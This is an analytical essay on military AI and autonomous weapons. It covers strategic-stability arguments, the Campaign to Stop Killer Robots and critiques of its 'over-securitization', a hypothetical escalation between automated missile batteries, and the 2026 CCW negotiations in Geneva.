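The sociologist Anthony King similarly argues in a 2025 book that armed forces use AI mainly to augment human judgement, not to replace it, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. India's World's *AI, Automation, and War* reports that King interviewed 126 people from armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies in countries including the United States and Britain. These interviews are much better evidence than press announcements, though they are probably less informative about China and Russia. Freedman's (2026) review in *Foreign Affairs*, *AI, Automation, and War*, highlights another of King's themes, the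 reliance of armed forces on large technology companies such as Microsoft and Palantir. These companies mostly sell software and computing, as one would expect if the race is largely about supporting roles.

The war in Ukraine has made the 2023 distinction between supporting AI and autonomous weapons less reassuring, since the same Hornet can play a supporting role or attack alone. The United States planned to add object recognition to its Reaper drones to help their operators, but this is also most of what a drone needs to choose a target for itself. States that compete only over supporting AI are therefore developing many of the parts of an autonomous weapon, whether or not they intend to assemble them. The idea of composite systems fits this well.

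### The dilemma about strategy

Strategic stability means that rival states have little incentive to strike first or enter an arms race, and that accidents are unlikely to escalate. In their 2018 article, Solovyeva and Hynek collected other writers' arguments that autonomous weapons would undermine this stability and compared them with the benefits that the weapons' supporters expect.

Robert Sparrow argues that once one country can deploy weapons that need no oversight, all others will have a powerful incentive to do the same. Nuclear weapons require materials that are expensive and hard to get, but autonomous weapons rely on technology that also has civilian uses, such as the commercial Nvidia module in the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. For this reason, a 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers called autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Other writers expect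 them to reach terrorists and criminal cartels through black markets, possibly without the safeguards that their first owners had built in.

Many critics also expect governments to go to war more readily. Markus Wagner, a legal scholar, argues that casualties are a major reason armed conflicts are not more common, and that a government sending machines would not face casualties of its own. Mark Gubrud adds that leaders could risk "expendable" robots in provocations they would never send soldiers to carry out. Christof Heyns fears that the public would lose interest and leave officials to decide on the use of force as a financial or diplomatic question.

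Solovyeva and Hynek list almost the same observation among the gains. Under the heading of reduced political costs, they again cite Gubrud and Wagner for the point that nobody mourns a machine, and Hin-Yan Liu for the claim that this could remove democratic resistance to a deployment. The idea that losing fewer soldiers makes force politically easier to use therefore appears on both sides of the dilemma. Whether this is good or bad depends on whether governments are currently too quick or too slow to use force, which facts about AI can't settle.

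A rich state that fights with robots may still suffer casualties from asymmetric retaliation. Its weaker enemy has few soldiers to shoot at, and Peter Asaro warns that the rich state's civilians may become the next-best targets. Patrick Lin and his co-authors suggest that the weaker side might try harder to acquire nuclear or biochemical weapons. A government that took these warnings seriously would not expect a robot war to be free of casualties, and might be hardly more willing to start one. The greater danger is probably a government that expects no casualties and discovers the retaliation later.

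Force multiplication is the easiest of the gains to accept. One robot may do the work of several soldiers, and one soldier might launch an attack by many robots at once. A weapon that needs no radio link also keeps working when the enemy jams communications. These advantages help the army that has them, but they do little for stability if the other side responds by arming faster.

Paul Scharre suggests that autonomous systems could improve stability. People can deviate from orders, but these systems do exactly what they are programmed to do, so leaders might have firmer control over their forces in a crisis. Other writers expect more precise weapons to make war less destructive. The most hopeful imagine wars in which each side sends only robots and can inflict only economic damage, until states give up war as a way of settling disputes. It is hard to see why the losing side would stop there,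 since it could still send people. Governments might also start wars more often if they cost only money.

Most of these arguments are about fully autonomous weapons, but some of the dangers don't require them. Bylina is meant to jam early-warning aircraft and satellites, among other targets. Jamming them kills nobody, but a state that suddenly lost its early warning could reasonably suspect that an attack was coming. The Defense AI Observatory (DAIO) in Hamburg lists command and control, faster decision-making and nuclear weapons among Russia's priorities for military AI. So even if Solovyeva and Hynek are right that the powers are mostly not racing for autonomous weapons, their competition in military AI can still make a crisis more dangerous.

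### When two automated defences meet

The fear of accidental war is mainly about speed. Noel Sharkey worries that two sides' very fast defence systems could react to each other and start a conflict before anyone had time to step in. Whether this would happen depends heavily on the rules each side gives its machines.

Suppose two hostile states have automated missile batteries on opposite shores of a narrow sea. Each battery needs one second to detect a launch, classify it and fire back at the launcher. A missile takes a minute to cross. A patrol drone from the eastern state drifts off course, and the western battery mistakes it for an attack and fires at it. The eastern battery detects the launch and fires at the western launcher, the western battery fires back, and the exchange continues. If an officer needs thirty seconds to understand the screen, about thirty missiles will be in the air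 by then, and none of those crossing the sea will have landed.

After the first mistake, the machines escalated without malfunctioning, because their rules treated every launch as hostile, allowed them to fire at launchers before anything had hit, and set no limit on the number of shots. People may then make things worse, because the officers on each side see a salvo coming towards them and can't know that a stray drone caused it. Sparrow argues that having so little time to judge whether an attack is under way pressures states to mobilise, which makes a war by mistake more likely. Gubrud adds that misreading the other side's moves may invite a pre-emptive strike.

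If both batteries may shoot only at objects heading for what they protect, the western battery still shoots down the drone, but the eastern one detects that the missile is not coming its way and does not fire. The incident ends with the loss of one drone, which a government can fairly easily treat as an accident because nobody has died. The automated guns that already defend warships work under similarly tight limits.

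A limit on the number of shots also helps. Suppose the western battery must stop after two shots until an officer approves more. It fires at the drone, the eastern battery fires back, and each fires once more. The western battery then stops, and so does the eastern one, because it reacts only to launches. One state can therefore end the exchange without an agreement and without knowing the other side's software. But the last missile goes unanswered, and a real mass attack might get through while the battery waits for approval, so a state that expects such an attack will be reluctant to accept the limit. The limit fails if the eastern battery has orders to keep firing until it has destroyed the launcher.

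Scharre's point about obedience holds in every version of the case, since the batteries always do exactly what they are programmed to do. This obedience gives leaders firm control only over situations they foresaw when they approved the rules. When two automated systems meet, the situation includes the other side's program, which the leaders have probably never seen.

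## Why no ban has been agreed, and what regulation might work

States could agree beforehand on limits like these, such as what an automated battery may fire at. After more than a decade of talks in Geneva, they have not agreed on any binding rules. In their 2023 article, Solovyeva and Hynek examined whether the strongest supporters of a ban had contributed to this failure.

Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013. They wanted a treaty against fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. The campaign grew to almost two hundred organisations and won the support of more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates, thousands of experts and many governments. It still had no treaty after ten years, though the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each ended in one much sooner. Solovyeva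 and Hynek think that some of the qualities that made the campaign popular also made it easy to dismiss. They don't argue against banning lethal autonomy or question the campaign's ethical aims.

### How a threat can be oversold

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, the main figures of the Copenhagen School of security studies, use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as an existential threat that requires emergency measures. Someone with standing makes the claim, and it succeeds only if the audience accepts that ordinary procedures are no longer enough. Campaigners for a preventive weapons ban have to do something similar. States mostly restrict weapons whose effects they have already seen, so they must be convinced that waiting would be worse than acting now.

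Solovyeva and Hynek use "over-securitization" to mean manipulating knowledge about a problem, intentionally or not, so that it looks far more urgent than expert debate would suggest. Earlier writers used the word for security policies that create new dangers, for example to migrants. Solovyeva and Hynek apply it to a campaign that gains supporters and spreads alarm, but in doing so gives its opponents better arguments.

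The definition is weak because it needs a standard for judging threats. Buzan and Wæver thought that nobody could measure objectively whether a threat was real. Solovyeva and Hynek broadly agree, yet they still compare the campaign's claims with what impartial experts would say. By the time they wrote, 4,502 people had signed the 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban. Solovyeva and Hynek treat the letter as a case of experts becoming activists, but it could just as easily count as expert opinion.

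They used discourse analysis. They collected statements and images from the campaign and from others who helped its cause, broke them into separate claims, and looked for claims that recurred or contradicted each other. They chose material they considered representative and say it is not exhaustive. This is enough to establish that the contradictions exist, but not how common they are or whether they influenced any diplomat.

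### Many speakers, several weapons

Solovyeva and Hynek use the term "hybridization" for the first mechanism of over-securitization. A campaign's audience starts to speak for the cause, until scientists, officials, companies and journalists are all describing the threat and nobody controls the description. By their count, 247 organisations and 3,253 individuals had pledged since 2018 not to take part in making or trading lethal autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a ban, as did 29 governments and other authorities, including Pakistan, Brazil, Austria and the Holy See.

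A poll by the research company Ipsos in December 2018 found that 61 per cent of respondents in 26 countries opposed killer robots, and Human Rights Watch published the figure in support of a ban. A second poll two years later, in 28 countries, again found more than three in five opposed. The polls are good evidence that the message had spread, but it is hard to tell from them what respondents thought they were opposing, which could have been anything from a drone to a humanoid robot. Hynek later studied public opinion himself in a 2025 survey on the acceptance of autonomous and remotely piloted drones.

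So many groups spoke on the issue that their definitions of the weapons conflicted. Human Rights Watch described weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, which would cover the Harpy, a drone that attacks radars. Amnesty International's definition required human targets, which would exclude the Harpy. The Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote that killer robots did not exist yet, while the group Stop Autonomous Weapons wrote that they were already here. If they did exist, a treaty would require armies to give them up, which is usually harder than forgoing weapons they do not have.

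Supporters of a ban also disagreed about whether it should cover only weapons that use AI. Some scientists wanted to ban weapons controlled by AI, but PAX thought sensors might be enough, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted that autonomous weapons do not necessarily use AI. If a definition doesn't require AI, it is hard to exclude landmines and missiles that armies have used for decades.

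Russia and China both made use of this. In 2017 Russia told the Geneva talks that no working samples of autonomous weapons existed, and that a preventive ban made little sense for such a broad and poorly understood class of weapon. In 2018 China said that there was no agreed definition and that states should discuss technical characteristics first. That year it also backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. Russia proposed defining the weapons as systems that work without any operator involvement. A ban with this definition might not cover any weapons, since somebody normally has to switch a weapon on.

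Solovyeva and Hynek are persuasive about the confusion, but they give very different texts equal weight. A newspaper headline does not commit anybody, and diplomats can read the campaign's official papers. By 2021 those papers gave a fairly careful description of weapons that can apply force without further approval for a period after activation, with their sensors determining the exact target, time and place. Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge that this is much closer to reality than the campaign's first definition.

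### Borrowed fears

The second mechanism is grafting, which means attaching a new norm to one that people already accept. Richard Price used the term in his study of landmines, where campaigners drew on the existing taboo against chemical weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek extend the idea to fears and fiction. They call grafting "diagonal" when a proposal for weapons law becomes attached to popular culture, because it crosses from one field into another.

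The main example is *The Terminator*. Newspapers illustrated articles about autonomous weapons with the film's humanoid robots, and the campaign could not stop them. Its launch statement in 2013 quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey saying that killer robots were not self-willed Terminators. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports the campaign, tried to talk journalists out of using the image and said he had "failed miserably". In 2020 Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, used the film to argue against the campaign. He said anyone would oppose killer robots if they meant Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the film, but the world was hardly on a slippery slope to Skynet.

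The campaign and its allies also linked the issue to general anxiety about AI, which made it easier for opponents to talk about AI's benefits. The United States said at the Geneva talks in 2018 that AI could help commanders notice civilians and strike more accurately, and China warned against prejudging a technology that had done much for human progress.

Supporters of a ban also added concerns about bias to their case. The campaign called a ban a feminist issue, and others warned that weapons might single out people by sex or race. Solovyeva and Hynek answer that human decisions are to blame for biased software, not the technology itself. This answer seems weak, because the source of the bias makes no difference to the person being targeted. They respond better to supporters who compared swarms of small armed drones to weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons are the most feared weapons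 of mass destruction, yet that fear has done little to get rid of them. Autonomous weapons also have defenders who expect benefits from using them, whereas the benefits claimed for nuclear weapons come from deterrence.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers looks like the best precedent because states agreed to it before the weapons were in general use, but it dealt with one specific weapon and one specific injury. Rosert and Sauer explain that although the weapon was unfamiliar, everyone could imagine going blind, and campaigners could point out that the damage was permanent and untreatable. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury, since a bullet does the same damage whether a robot or a soldier fires it. The objection is to how the decision to fire was made and whether a person made it. Solovyeva and Hynek add that the military effect of such weapons might even be beneficial under some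 conditions, if they turned out to be more precise.

The laser campaign was also quieter. The ICRC took up the issue in 1989 and, according to Rosert and Sauer, relied on expertise to persuade governments and did not shame them in public. This supports the idea that expert persuasion can sometimes achieve more than public alarm. A competing explanation is that governments had already given some ground, since the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed with each other that same year to refrain from dangerous military activities, including the use of such lasers.

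### Whether the campaign is to blame

The replies from Moscow, Beijing and Washington show that vague definitions were useful to opponents, but not that better definitions would have changed an opponent's mind. Even if the campaign had used one exact definition from the start and no newspaper had ever printed a picture of the Terminator, a state that expected to gain from autonomous weapons would still have had a reason to refuse. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a refusal by any one of the 128 member states is enough to block a treaty there.

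Hynek's own theory of power supports this view, since it treats rules of procedure and the positions of strong states as independent causes. He and Solovyeva devoted a chapter of the 2022 book to power, so they presumably never thought the campaign's mistakes fully explained the lack of a ban. The 2023 article gives the other causes much less space.

It is also unclear which part of this mechanism hinders a ban. Solovyeva and Hynek admit that other disarmament campaigns had broad coalitions too. They think problems arise when a broad coalition campaigns against a weapon that is complex and already familiar from science fiction. But cyberweapons are also complex and have no treaty, even though no film like *The Terminator* has shaped the debate about them. Complexity may therefore explain most of the failure to agree a ban, and *The Terminator* rather little.

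Rosert and Sauer, whose similar criticism came three years earlier, gave the campaign more credit, reporting near unanimity among governments that civil society had put the subject on the UN's agenda. Their remedies were also more ambitious:

- Campaigners should argue that killing by machine violates human dignity, and rely less on the claim that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers.
- They should ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon.
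- They should stay in the CCW but contest its consensus principle and lobby for majority votes.

The dignity argument has a clear advantage, because it still holds if the software improves. A duty of human control also avoids some of the trouble with definitions, since it applies to any weapon an army uses, although states would then have to define "control". The voting proposal is the least plausible, because the states that benefit from a veto would presumably veto its removal.

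The campaign has since moved some way in this direction. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* now describes its policy as a call for new international law to ensure human control over force, although the campaign still collects signatures for a treaty banning killer robots. Its allies use the other argument. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said better technology cannot fix the ethical problem of leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm.

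### The Geneva talks in 2026

Events in 2026 came close to testing the argument about vagueness, because the states settled on a definition. In October 2025, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed the definition among the key disagreements and thought the CCW's group of government experts might well fail to reach consensus. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations (2026) preparatory committee. All 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

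The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, gives an idea of the wording. It describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. "A target" is broader than the human target that Solovyeva and Hynek require, and the wording is quite close to the definitions they had criticised as too loose, so states could evidently work with a loose definition when they wanted to.

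By then, many states supported negotiations. In August the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, five voted against and nine abstained, according to Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), a digest of press coverage.

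The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day because it did not want observers such as the European Union to speak. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that Russia kept blocking formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

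At 4:30 on the Saturday morning, the delegates announced a compromise under which states will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The decision doesn't say that the instrument will be legally binding. ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement, while the campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate".

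Much of this counts against over-securitization as the main cause. In 2017 and 2018 Russia and China complained that nobody knew what the weapons were. By November 2026 the states had agreed on what they were, but Russia was still obstructing progress, now over who was allowed to speak. According to Semblen, the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, an objection that no definition could meet. The leading opponents seem to have used vagueness as a convenient argument, and they had others. The votes also suggest that alarm about killer robots did not deter most governments.

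Solovyeva and Hynek could fairly reply that a clearer campaign might have produced the definition years earlier, when fewer armies were using such weapons. Their theory might also fit hesitant governments better than it fits Russia. According to Stanciuc, France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Such governments might respond to a more careful case. But the hostile replies that Solovyeva and Hynek quote come from Russia, China and the United States, so their article offers little evidence of how hesitant governments decided.

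The consensus rule also doesn't fully explain the lack of a treaty, because a willing majority could agree one outside the CCW, as states did on landmines in 1997. According to Semblen, the campaign said in August that more than 120 countries supported a binding treaty, about as many as signed the landmine treaty in December 1997. Yet a Brazilian diplomat said that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours in Geneva because they feared leaving with nothing. They may value a treaty less if the main producers stay out. A country that gives up autonomous weapons may still have to face them, whereas giving up landmines leaves fewer mines in its own soil whatever Russia does.

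### What a modest agreement could contain

Solovyeva and Hynek end by suggesting that an expert-led debate within an institution might suit autonomous weapons better than a campaign for a total ban. Experts would sort out the technical questions, and states would adopt only the rules they could all accept. The suggestion is a few lines long and includes no draft rules. Hynek returned to the regulation of emerging technology in a 2026 article on synthetic biology and AI.

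The CCW already works much like this. Government experts met for three years, agreed on a text by consensus and passed it to a conference where any state could object. This method produced a definition, which is more than most observers expected, and then a promise of further talks. Its weakness is that the least willing state determines how strict an agreement can be. If that state insists on something like Russia's 2018 definition, everyone can sign a prohibition that affects no weapons.

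A small agreement could still be worth having if it dealt with a danger that the military powers share, such as a war started by two automated batteries reacting to a stray drone. A rule that such batteries may fire only at objects heading for what they protect would restrict each side fairly little, and states could agree to it without settling whether machines can respect human dignity. Inspectors could hardly check compliance, but each side would have some reason to follow the rule even unobserved, since it lowers the risk of a war that neither wants. The campaign set out to protect civilians, but a rule protecting the enemy's civilians would not give a state that reason to comply.
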